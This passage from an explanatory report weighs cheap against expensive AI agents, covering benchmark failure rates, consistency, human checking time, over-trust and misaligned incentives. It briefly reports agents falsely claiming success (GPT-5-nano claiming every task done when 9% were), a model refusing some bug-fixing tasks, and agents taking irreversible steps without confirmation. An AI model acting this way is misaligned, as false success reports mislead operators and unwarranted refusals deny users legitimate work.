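Bug fixing is the best case for a cheap agent. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on fixing bugs over several turns of conversation, with AI models playing the developer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 4.3 yuan (about 60 cents) per task, while Claude Opus 5 cost 170 yuan (about $24). DeepSeek eventually completed 76% of the tasks and Opus 81%, and DeepSeek needed about half a turn more on average. Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $100 per task and also completed 76%, partly because it refused some tasks.

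Suppose each turn takes ten minutes of a developer's time, at $60 an hour. Opus's shorter conversations then save about $5 a task, but Opus costs over $23 more. To make up the difference, each failure it avoids would have to save about $450, or more than seven hours of work. Counting turns probably underestimates the developer's effort, because the simulated developer learns from automatic tests what is still broken, while a real one may have to find out by hand. But DeepSeek's changes may take less time to review, because they were shorter, with a median of 184 lines against 572 for Opus.

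### Why the token price misleads

The price per token can mislead even before anyone counts human time. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) tested four models on 35 tasks, each of which required an agent to install a program-analysis tool, such as a bug finder, and run it on existing software. GPT-5-nano had the lowest token prices, at a tenth of Gemini 3 Flash's for input and less than a seventh for output. It was also the weakest of the four and used the most calls and the most time, averaging 144 minutes per task against Gemini's 36.

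A weak model tries more approaches before it finishes or gives up, and each one uses tokens. Failed runs took about four times as long as successful ones and cost 27% more, even though they produced nothing usable. Frequent failures therefore raise a model's average cost per run.

The software around the model also made a large difference. Bouzenia and colleagues built an agent specifically for this work, which goes through fixed stages and must produce evidence before finishing. It succeeded on 75% of tasks with GPT-5-mini. Gemini 3 Flash, which costs more per token, succeeded on 63% in a general-purpose coding agent and on 23% in an agent that writes its whole script in advance. Buyers who compare only models may miss a cheaper way to reduce failures.

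In Xu and Wu's test, GPT-5.5 cost 6.5 times as much as GPT-5.4 mini, even though it used about 13% fewer tokens per task. A manager who watched only token use would think the two cost about the same.

### Average accuracy and consistency

Two agents with the same average accuracy can require very different amounts of checking. Suppose each gets half of a company's purchase orders right. One handles every order in euros correctly and gets every order in dollars wrong, while the other is right half the time in either currency. A manager can use the first agent for euro orders and do the dollar orders by hand, but has to check everything the second agent does.

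Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference by running 15 models five times on each task. If *p* is the share of runs in which a model succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This score is 1 if the model always passes or always fails the task, and 0 if it passes half the time. The predictable agent in the example would score 1 and the unpredictable one 0, although both are right half the time.

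Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which counts against the idea that cheap agents are especially erratic. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs vary more. But an agent that fails a task every time also gets a perfect consistency score, so small models may score well partly because they reliably fail the hard tasks. The tests were also fairly small, with 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks.

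The gap between models can widen when only the tasks a model passes every time are counted. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on answering questions about a program, writing tests and reorganising code, with the same simple software around each model. GPT 5.4 passed 38% of attempts and passed 29% of tasks all three times, which is about three quarters of its average score. The open-weight GLM 5 passed 24% of attempts but only 12% of tasks all three times, about half its average score.

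Newer models can also be inconsistent on more tasks. In Claw-Eval, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80.8% of tasks at least once and 70.8% every time. Its successor, Opus 4.8, improved on both measures, to 91.3% and 75.2%, but the share of tasks passed only sometimes rose from 10% to about 16%. Past success on such a task is a weak reason for an operator to stop checking the agent's work.

### Are stronger models' errors harder to spot?

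The errors that better models still make may be harder to notice. GPT-4's two largest sources of error in the 2024 version of WorkBench were badly formatted commands and emails to made-up addresses, both fairly easy to notice. Today's best models have nearly eliminated these, but one error that remains is more subtle. When asked whether the number of engaged users had grown faster than the average session length, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the growth in users with the session length itself instead of its growth. A manager would have to redo the comparison to catch that.

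Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest model's weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. This is one experienced user's impression, though it fits the WorkBench example.

An agent could help by flagging which of its answers the operator should doubt. Rabanser and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence after each task. Newer models are better *calibrated*, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But a model that reports 80% on every task can be perfectly calibrated without showing which answers to check. To show that, it has to report higher confidence on the answers it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Recent models have generally improved at this on the customer service tasks, but not noticeably on the research tasks, where some of the latest are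 worse.

However, weak models can also report success when they have failed. In one of the general-purpose agents that Bouzenia and colleagues tested, GPT-5-nano reported success on every task, but a manual check confirmed only 9%. Gemini 3 Flash reported success on 87% of tasks, and the check confirmed 63%. An operator who trusted these reports would accept about 91 bad results per hundred tasks from GPT-5-nano and about 24 from Gemini.

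Automatic tests can also miss unfinished work. In SWE Atlas, 60% to 80% of each model's reorganised code would pass if the program only had to keep working. Far less passed once graders also checked for old code the agent should have removed and other unfinished structural work, which the next developer would have to clean up. Open-weight models did worse on both checks than the leading closed models.

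Reading an agent's transcript doesn't always reveal the problem either. Ye and colleagues gave an AI judge full transcripts from five models, along with the grading rules. The judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations, such as taking an irreversible step before getting confirmation. Human reviewers, who didn't know which grader had flagged a case, agreed that all 12 were violations. It is unknown whether people reading the same transcripts would have caught more.

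None of this evidence compares how often people miss each model's errors. That comparison matters little where failure rates differ widely. Fable 5 fails on 2.3 of every hundred WorkBench tasks, and Qwen3.5 fails about 13 times as often, so an operator who missed one in 13 of Qwen3.5's failures would let through as many errors as one who missed all of Fable 5's. The failure rates of GPT 5.4 and GLM 5 Turbo are close enough that a small difference in how easy their errors are to notice could outweigh the difference in how often they fail.

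### The strongest models also need supervision

Leading models fail much more often on longer work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a December test of 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays, with changing responsibilities and company rules to follow. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 other models each completed less than 20%.

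Small differences on short tasks may add up to large ones over a day. If a day consisted of twenty independent tasks, an agent that completes 97.7% of tasks, like Fable 5 in WorkBench, would finish the day without a failure 63% of the time. An agent that completes 88%, like Kimi K2.6, would do so 8% of the time. A cheap model may therefore be less adequate for longer assignments than it seemed on short ones.

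The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and held them to the standard it expects of people. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (summarised by Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

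Newer models still needed supervision. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A buyer who relied on the index would have expected both to need about the same amount of correction.

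Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to stop at their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about letting a model decide whether its own draft is good enough.

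## How much human time does a better system save?

Ali Merali of Yale's economics department ran two large experiments that timed people using models of different quality. The experiments measured how much time people spend on a weaker model's work, which benchmarks don't show. Other researchers had already run similar tests with machine translation, speech recognition and automatic warnings.

Nearly all of these studies measure a person's total time on a task, so they don't separate instructing, checking and correcting the AI from the person's own work. The difference in total time between two systems is still useful, because it shows how much extra work of any kind the weaker one leaves.

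### Translators using 13 models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) tested 300 professional translators recruited through the freelance sites Freelancer and Fiverr. Each translated one short English text into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic unaided, then five more with one of 13 language models or, in the control group, with no AI. They earned $10 for the set and $2 more for each translation that experienced translators graded at least 6 out of 7, so they had a reason to be quick and careful.

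Merali ranked the models by *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train them. More compute usually makes a model more capable. The largest model in the experiment had a little over a hundred times as much as the smallest.

Having any AI cut the average time per text from 601 seconds to 414. Among translators with AI, each tenfold increase in compute saved another 51 seconds, or 12.3%. The standard error implies a range of about 20 to 82 seconds for the true saving. A calculation done in percentages, which gives less weight to very slow translations, puts the saving at about 9%.

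Translators with weaker models took longer and still produced worse translations. Their grades were a quarter of a point lower on the seven-point scale for each tenfold drop in compute.

The time saved differed greatly between faster and slower translators. Merali split them by their speed on the unaided text. A tenfold increase in compute saved the faster half 4.9% of their time, which could be chance, and the slower half 21.1%. This suggests that companies that keep the top models from new hires to save money, as some did in 2026, may be keeping them from the people who would save the most time. However, slower translators are not necessarily new ones, and one ten-minute text is a rough measure of skill.

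### Consultants, analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, December 2025), a second paper with the same main title, described a similar experiment on office work. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each did a task from their own profession, such as choosing a steel supplier or working out whether a new checkout page had increased sales. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Each participant was given one of 13 models or no AI, and earned $15, or $30 if an experienced professional graded the work 5 or higher out of 7.

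Merali's main result is that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. Some of that may be the benefit of having any AI, so the figure doesn't quite measure the extra time a task takes with a model that is a year out of date. Merali dated each model by the months between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the model's release, and gave the people without AI a date of zero. Even if every model had saved the same amount of time, the line relating date to time per task would slope downwards, because the people at its starting point had no AI.

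A separate calculation excludes the people without AI and compares models by training compute. Tenfold more compute is associated with about 6% less time, roughly half the saving in the translation experiment. If compute made no difference, a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance about 31% of the time. Given the standard error, the true effect could plausibly range from 16% less time to 6% more.

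Even the evidence that AI saves time compared with no AI is weaker than it looks. Merali reports that access to AI raised earnings per minute by 81%, but average time fell only from about 26 minutes 40 seconds to 25 minutes, a change too small to distinguish from chance. These results can both be true if some people finished very quickly. Someone who finishes a $15 task in three minutes earns $5 a minute, which raises average earnings per minute a lot but lowers average time only a little. Average time is the more relevant measure for an employer who pays by the hour.

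#### Tasks that needed other software

Merali calls four of the nine tasks agentic, meaning they required several steps in other software or documents, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet or finding figures in long reports. But participants had to carry out those steps themselves, because all 13 models worked as text-only chatbots, not as AI agents.

AI raised total earnings by $0.34 a minute on the agentic tasks and by $1.58 a minute on the others. Newer models also seemed to help less with agentic work, with each year of progress cutting the time by 4.8%, compared with 10.7% on other tasks. But when Merali adjusted for participants' backgrounds and experience with AI, the reductions were 9.6% for agentic tasks and 10.5% for the others, and the agentic figure could still be due to chance. So the experiment gives good evidence that a chatbot helps less when the work happens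 outside the chat, but very little evidence about whether a better model matters less there. It doesn't show what happens when the AI carries out the steps itself.

#### Why better models didn't produce better work

For the tasks that needed no other software, Merali also had graders mark answers that the models produced alone. Scores rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged around 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, and which model they had made no measurable difference.

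People improved the drafts of a weak model, whose own answers scored 3.3 to 3.7, but made the strongest models' drafts worse. Merali's explanation is that people can only improve work slightly better than their own, and stop once a draft seems good enough. Or participants may have given the chatbot only part of the task, so the strong models never produced their best answers for them. Participants don't seem to have lowered the grade on purpose, since a 5 would have doubled their pay.

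The people with weak models also didn't take measurably longer to reach 4.35. If office staff behave the same way, they bring every draft to about the same standard in about the same time, and the company loses little time or quality by using a cheaper model. The larger waste would be the time people spend making good drafts worse.

That reading relies on many null results from a fairly small sample. The translators' work, by contrast, improved with better models, by about 0.25 points per tenfold increase in compute. The office experiment is too imprecise to rule out a gain of that size.

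### Fewer corrections, but not always less time

Researchers were timing professional translators as they corrected machine output before language models were common. In 2016, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn had translators correct the output of nine versions of a translation system, some of which had deliberately been made worse. They scored each version with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a machine translation matches a human one. According to Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, each extra BLEU point saved 0.16 seconds per word, or 3–4%. On a 1,000-word document, the gap between the worst and best versions would come to about 15 minutes.

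Zouhar and colleagues then repeated the exercise with 13 newer systems. Most were close in quality, as they would be for a company choosing between suppliers. Fifteen professionals corrected English-to-Czech translations of documents including news, a lease, an audit report and technical instructions. They also received, unlabelled, a professional's translation and an untranslated version, which they had to translate from scratch. The table shows some of the results.

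| What the editor started from | BLEU score | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| A professional's translation | – | 3.2 |
| System M08 | 36.4 | 4.1 |
| System M01, the weakest | 25.4 | 5.1 |
| Nothing | – | 6.0 |
| System M10 | 37.4 | 6.5 |
| System M11 | 37.4 | 8.0 |

Editors changed fewer words when the system was better, but they didn't finish sooner. Correcting the output of M10, one of the best systems, took longer than correcting that of M01, the worst. For six of the 13 systems, correcting the output took longer than translating from scratch. Across all the systems, those with higher scores tended to take very slightly longer to correct.

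Noise is probably part of the explanation. Only one editor worked on each system's version of a document, so a system that happened to get slow editors looks bad. The timings also include breaks that editors weren't supposed to take. But reading and deciding take time even when there is little to change. Zouhar and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that the fluent output of newer systems is harder to correct because the mistakes are less obvious. They advise translation companies not to expect a small improvement in a system's score to save much editing time.

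The amount of checking the company asked for affected human time more than its choice of system did. A second group of professionals reviewed the corrected translations and some uncorrected output from M11. Human time totaled about 4 seconds a word when M11's output went straight to a reviewer, and more than 10 when an editor corrected it first. However, reviewers marked about three times as much error in the uncorrected text.

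*The RealHumanEval* (2024) timed 243 programmers working with seven language models of differing ability, either as a chatbot or as an autocomplete tool. It found that programmers were more productive with models that scored higher on benchmarks, but that the gains were not proportional to the differences in scores. The programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance, so a buyer who asks staff which model saves them more time may get the wrong answer.

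### When correcting takes longer than starting again

A tool can also be so bad that people would be quicker without it. Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, looked for that point in transcription. They paid online workers to transcribe TED talks, starting from computer transcripts of varying accuracy. They lowered the accuracy by having the software search less thoroughly, so the transcripts had the kinds of mistakes speech recognition really makes.

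Correcting a software-generated transcript was faster than typing one from scratch only when the *word error rate*, roughly the share of words the software got wrong, was below about 30%. Above that, correcting took longer because workers had to listen, read, and find and fix each error, whereas someone typing from scratch mostly listens and types.

Workers were slow to delete very bad transcripts. When more than half the words were wrong, 43% of workers cleared the text, compared with 7% when fewer than 30% were wrong. Typical times kept rising until the error rate reached around 45%, so between 30% and 45%, many people were repairing transcripts they should have deleted. In a smaller test with 16 people, those who had seen good transcripts were less willing to give up on bad ones. Similarly, people supervising a cheap agent that usually does well could be less willing to discard its bad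 drafts.

The best-known threshold of this kind comes from research on *diagnostic aids*, which warn people about something they might miss, such as a knife in a suitcase or two aircraft on a collision course. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies and concluded that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. This figure is based on overall performance, including accuracy and reaction time, and not only on hours.

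*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains where the 70% comes from. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly hurt or made no significant difference. They fitted a straight line to the scores, which crossed zero at 70%, with a margin of error from 63% to 77%. Rein and colleagues redid the analysis using stricter rules for including studies and the actual size of each effect. Their line crossed zero at 65%, with a much wider margin, from 39% to 72%.

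Individual studies were scattered far from the line. In one, an aid that was right 67% of the time greatly helped people search a display. In another, an aid that was right 80% of the time did not help people fly drones. Reliability alone explained only about a quarter of the variation, so a buyer should not treat 70% as a pass mark for an AI agent.

Measured reliability also depends on what counts as a test. Rein and colleagues examined whether FAA software that warns controllers about possible conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show more widely. Its accuracy was comfortably above the threshold when they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it rightly ignored, but without that credit it fell below even the 39% at the bottom of their range. A seller could similarly lower an agent's measured failure rate by adding tasks that hardly any agent would fail.

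### A slope and a threshold can be the same line

These results seem to disagree about how much a slightly worse system matters, but they come from different comparisons. The translation experiment compared systems with one another and found that each step down in quality adds a little time. The studies of transcription and diagnostic aids compared using a system with using none, and found that below a certain quality the tool is useless.

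If the time a person needs to finish a task rises steadily as the system gets worse, it will eventually exceed the time the person would need to do the task alone. The time doesn't jump at this threshold. A transcript with 31% of its words wrong takes only slightly longer to correct than one with 29%. The costs that Patwardhan and colleagues calculated for GDPval follow the same pattern. If a person fully redoes each failed task, using GPT-5 or o4-mini is cheaper than unaided work, while using GPT-4o is more expensive.

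If both candidate systems are well above the threshold, the buyer needs only the slope to estimate how many extra minutes of human time the cheaper one will take on the average task, and can compare those minutes with the saving on inference. If the cheaper system is below the threshold, it is worse than both the better system and having people do the work themselves, so the buyer should compare those two options instead.

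In principle, the threshold also limits how much time a bad draft can waste. Someone who immediately recognises that a draft is hopeless loses only the time it took to look at it, however bad the draft is. But Gaur's workers show why a company can't count on this.

The time a manager spends can drop suddenly when the company changes how it works. If an agent becomes reliable enough that the manager reads one supplier report in ten instead of all of them, most of the 40 minutes of reading per report disappears at once. A slightly worse agent that keeps the manager reading every report would take far more of the manager's time than these slopes imply. None of the studies measured this effect, because participants had to work on every task.

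### What the extra minutes cost

The results of the translation experiment are the easiest to convert into money. The translators earned an average of $1.18 a minute, so the 51 seconds that a tenfold weaker model added to each text cost about $1. At the lower estimate of 9%, the added time cost about 73 cents. Merali reports that inference for all of the nearly 1,400 assisted translations cost less than a dollar in total, or under a tenth of a cent each. Switching to a free model would therefore have saved less per text than the cost of one second of a translator's time. For short chats like these, a buyer should choose whichever model saves people the most time.

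Agents use far more computing, which makes the choice closer. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), running the OpenHands agent system on office and technical tasks cost an average of $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, a difference of $1.45. In the supplier report example, the expensive model cost $4.50 more than the cheap one.

If a better model saves a fixed percentage of a person's time, it is worth its price only on tasks that take the person long enough:

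break-even human time per task = difference in inference price ÷ (cost of a minute × share of time saved)

The table applies this at $60 an hour, with the three estimates of what tenfold more training compute saves.

| Share of human time saved | $1.45 dearer per task | $4.50 dearer per task |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (translation) | 12 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 9% (translation, lower estimate) | 16 minutes | 50 minutes |
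| 6% (office work, may be chance) | 24 minutes | 75 minutes |

The manager in the example spends 40 minutes reading each report and occasionally an hour correcting one, so the better model would just about pay for itself at 12% but not at 9% or 6%. For a task that the operator can check in five minutes, the cheaper model is the better value in every cell. These results favour expensive models less than most of the failure-rate comparisons did, mainly because the slopes are small.

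These estimates of time saved may be too low for agents. A translator using a chatbot sees each answer as it arrives and can fix a bad sentence immediately. An agent's operator may find out only at the end that the agent misread the request at the start, and then has to redo an hour's work. The tasks in Merali's experiments took between ten minutes and an hour, so a mistake found late could waste little time. However, an operator who leaves the agent to work alone spends less time on the task, so a better model can save less of it.

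The table also assumes that paying more gets the buyer a model with ten times the training compute. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, newer models can perform better with less compute, and some expensive models, like GPT-4 Turbo in the WorkBench test, are old.

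## How much do people check, and what gets through?

In the timing experiments, people had to work on every output they received. At work, a manager can skim a report, decide that it looks fine and send it on. A cheaper agent then adds nothing to the manager's hours, however often it fails, and the extra failures reach the finance department. A company that measures only the manager's time will miss part of the cost, and it will miss more when the manager checks less.

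### How much checking is worth doing

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo treats checking as a search, using a formula from a 1946 US Navy report on search methods. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it rises with the time spent looking:

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−checking time ÷ average time to find an error)

If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a five-minute check catches 63% of errors, a ten-minute check 86% and a fifteen-minute check 95%. Each extra minute catches fewer errors than the one before, so at some point another minute costs more than it saves.

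In Lijo's example, an error takes 10 minutes to repair if the checker finds it and 600 minutes to deal with if the checker misses it, so catching one saves 590 minutes. The checker should keep going until the share of drafts with an unfound error falls to 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. At that point, another minute of checking would find an error in about one draft in 590, so it would save about one minute on average.

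If the agent fails on fewer than 0.85% of tasks to begin with, checking doesn't pay at all, though it takes hundreds of error-free checks to show that an agent is that reliable. Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the natural logarithm of the failure rate:

best checking time = average time to find an error × ln(failure rate ÷ 0.85%)

| Failure rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Drafts with an escaped error |
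|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 15% | 14.4 minutes | 94% | 0.85% |
| 50% | 20.4 minutes | 98% | 0.85% |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that someone who checks the right amount lets through the same share of errors whichever agent they use, as long as checking is worthwhile at all. A worse agent takes up more of their time but doesn't lower the quality of what they send on.

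The 5% and 15% rows match the two agents in the supplier report example. Using Lijo's times, switching to the cheap agent adds 5.5 minutes of checking and a minute of repairs to each report. At $60 an hour, that time costs about $6.50. The company saves $4.50 on inference, so it loses $2 a report.

Making errors easier to find can matter as much as making them rarer. Suppose the cheap agent links every price to its source, so that an error takes 2.5 minutes to find instead of 5. The best checking time falls to 8.9 minutes, the same as for the expensive agent, and 0.42% of reports go out with an error. The cheap agent is then clearly better value, even though it still fails three times as often as the expensive one.

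Some of these results depend on Lijo's modelling choices. He assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work and that the checker never raises a false alarm. When he tried other search curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm, and the share of escaped errors varied with the failure rate. The result also changes a little if people stop at the first error they find instead of reading for a planned time. Errors then escape slightly more often with a more reliable agent, in 0.84% of drafts when it fails 2% of the time and in 0.60% when it fails 30% of the time.

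The checker in this model knows how often the agent fails and cares as much about other people's time as about their own. These assumptions matter more to a buyer choosing between agents, because real operators often don't know the failure rate and may not feel the effects of an error that affects another department.

### Why over-trust looks like a saving

If the company switches to the cheap agent and the manager still checks each report for 8.9 minutes, extra repairs add less than a minute of the manager's time per report. Counting only the manager's time, the company keeps about $3.70 of its $4.50 saving per report. But the manager now misses errors in 2.5% of reports instead of 0.85%, and other people spend an average of ten more minutes per report dealing with them. Overall, the company loses $6.50 per report, more than three times what it would have lost if the manager had checked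 for longer.

Lijo works through a larger mistake, in which a worker believes that an agent fails a tenth as often as it does. If both the true and believed failure rates are high enough to make checking worthwhile, the worker spends about 12 minutes less on each task, but the extra errors that get through waste about 46 minutes. Someone who thinks the agent fails ten times as often as it does wastes only about seven minutes a task. An operator with an untested agent should therefore probably assume the higher failure rate.

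In a well-known experiment that fits this pattern, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. The table shows their results, as Lijo reports them, and the break-even cost he calculates from them.

| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | – |
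| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

Consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner but were wrong more often, and those who also had the prompting overview were even faster and made even more errors. Using AI on this task saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer later took less than about 48 minutes. A client who had already acted on the advice would usually lose far more than that.

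This experiment compares using AI with not using it. Over-trust isn't the only possible explanation for the result. The consultants may have had little to lose from a wrong answer, in which case even someone who knew exactly how unreliable GPT-4 was might have checked very little. Lijo acknowledges that the published data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Lijo also tested over-trust directly, using AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs containing nine figures from company accounts. Under its instructions, each line it looked up counted as 3 minutes of work and each escaped error as ten hours. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it let no errors through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure escaped in 22.5% of the briefs. By the time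 values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of cleanup.

Adding a warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. It checked more when Lijo told it the failure rate was higher, but its checking didn't follow the logarithm, because it nearly always looked up every line or none. These results are weak evidence about people, who seldom know the failure rate or the loss from a mistake.

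### How well people check an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent produces a *trace*, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots, meant to show users what it did.

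In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 people who finished it got a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent hadn't found the child's ticket price and had estimated it. Three of those six people noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

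The second study tested three ways of summarising a trace. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took longer to use, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the flowchart. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, but that is weak evidence that the agent read the right number off the page.

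For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. People who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and the published averages imply that none of the gain came from catching more errors. People accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They were more confident when they made this mistake with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

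GDPval calculated costs as if reviewers caught every bad draft, but these people missed nearly half after about four minutes of checking. If Lijo's search curve applies, they needed roughly five minutes on average to find an error, close to the figure in his invented example. Catching 95% of the errors would then take about 15 minutes per answer.

Ordinary operators may well miss more than the participants in the third study, who had nothing else to do. Several of those participants said they would want a lighter check in everyday use. None of the three studies compared a cheap model with an expensive one. The second used GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5, but their tasks and displays also differed.

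### Complacency and fatigue

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never do. One of that 24% explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which would catch a cardboard box priced at $900 but would miss one priced at $1.10 instead of $0.90. These answers are self-reported, and much of the AI use was outside work, so they may overstate how much people check.

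Using a checking tool doesn't guarantee a real check. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some still accepted a chatbot's wrong answers, and some checked an answer by asking the same chatbot again.

Automation researchers use the word *complacency* for the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. According to *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), automating the gathering of information often helps people do a task better, while automating the decision can leave them less able to notice errors and recover from them. An agent that recommends a supplier automates both steps. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied on AI more when its work was harder to check. Making people think about a task before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance,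 but the extra effort adds to the work of supervision.

Most of this research doesn't vary how good the AI is, but Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* does. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, and Dell'Acqua randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on the résumés, were less likely to follow its recommendations automatically, and assessed the candidates more accurately than recruiters with the better AI.

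The worse AI therefore led to more work and better results, the opposite of what happened to the manager who kept checking for 8.9 minutes. The difference probably depends on whether people notice that the AI is worse. A recruiter can read a résumé and see that a recommendation makes no sense, but a manager reading a polished supplier report gets no such hint. So a company can't count on its staff to become more careful after it buys a cheaper agent, and if they do, it has to pay for the extra time.

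People who do keep checking AI's work may tire. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) reports a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, conducted in January 2026 according to Search Engine Journal. According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little.

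BCG says this kind of fatigue can increase employees' errors. But a survey taken in a single month can't show that fatigue is the cause, since the people who oversee the most AI may have harder jobs. The published figures also don't separate people with reliable agents from people with unreliable ones. If fatigue does slow people down, errors take longer to find. In Lijo's example, raising the average search time from 5 minutes to 6 lets a fifth more errors through, even when people check the right amount.

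### When the error is somebody else's problem

An operator who knows exactly how unreliable an agent is may still check too little, because other people bear the consequences of its errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI, or pass it to an AI and check the result. The worker is perfectly rational but has less at stake than the employer.

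In the paper's main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Suppose doing the task by hand takes 2.5 points of effort. A worker who passes it to the AI and doesn't check saves 2.5 points and loses 1.4 through extra failures, so the choice is sensible for the worker, who gains 1.1. The employer saves 0.75 points but loses 2.6, which leaves it 1.85 points worse off than before it bought the AI.

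Huang and colleagues also show that a better AI can lower the quality of some people's work, because those who are bad at checking may hand over tasks they used to do well themselves.

The same incentive distorts the choice between a cheap agent and an expensive one. Suppose the manager in the supplier report example cares about only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to an escaped error. Checking is then worth the manager's time only when the failure rate is above 10%, instead of above 0.85%. The manager sends on the expensive agent's reports unread, so 5% of them go out with errors. The manager checks each of the cheap agent's reports for two minutes, and 10% of them still go out with errors.

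The table compares this manager with one who checks the right amount and one who over-trusts the cheap agent. It shows what changes per report when the company switches from the expensive agent to the cheap one. The figures use Lijo's times and a cost of $60 an hour for everyone.

| How the manager checks | Extra time for the manager | Extra time for others | Apparent result | Full result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
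| Knows the failure rate and counts all the damage | 6.5 minutes | None | Loses $2.00 | Loses $2.00 |
| Checks as if nothing had changed | 0.8 minutes | 10 minutes | Saves $3.70 | Loses $6.50 |
| Counts a tenth of the damage | 2.5 minutes | 30 minutes | Saves $2.00 | Loses $28.00 |

The apparent result includes the AI bill and the manager's hours, which is more than most companies track. The company would see a loss only in the first case, where the actual loss is smallest. The failure rates and times are invented, and if errors cost less, the cheap agent could be the better choice in all three cases. But whatever the numbers, if a company leaves out the time of the people who receive the errors, the cheap agent will look best when staff check too little.

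### Will checking get cheaper?

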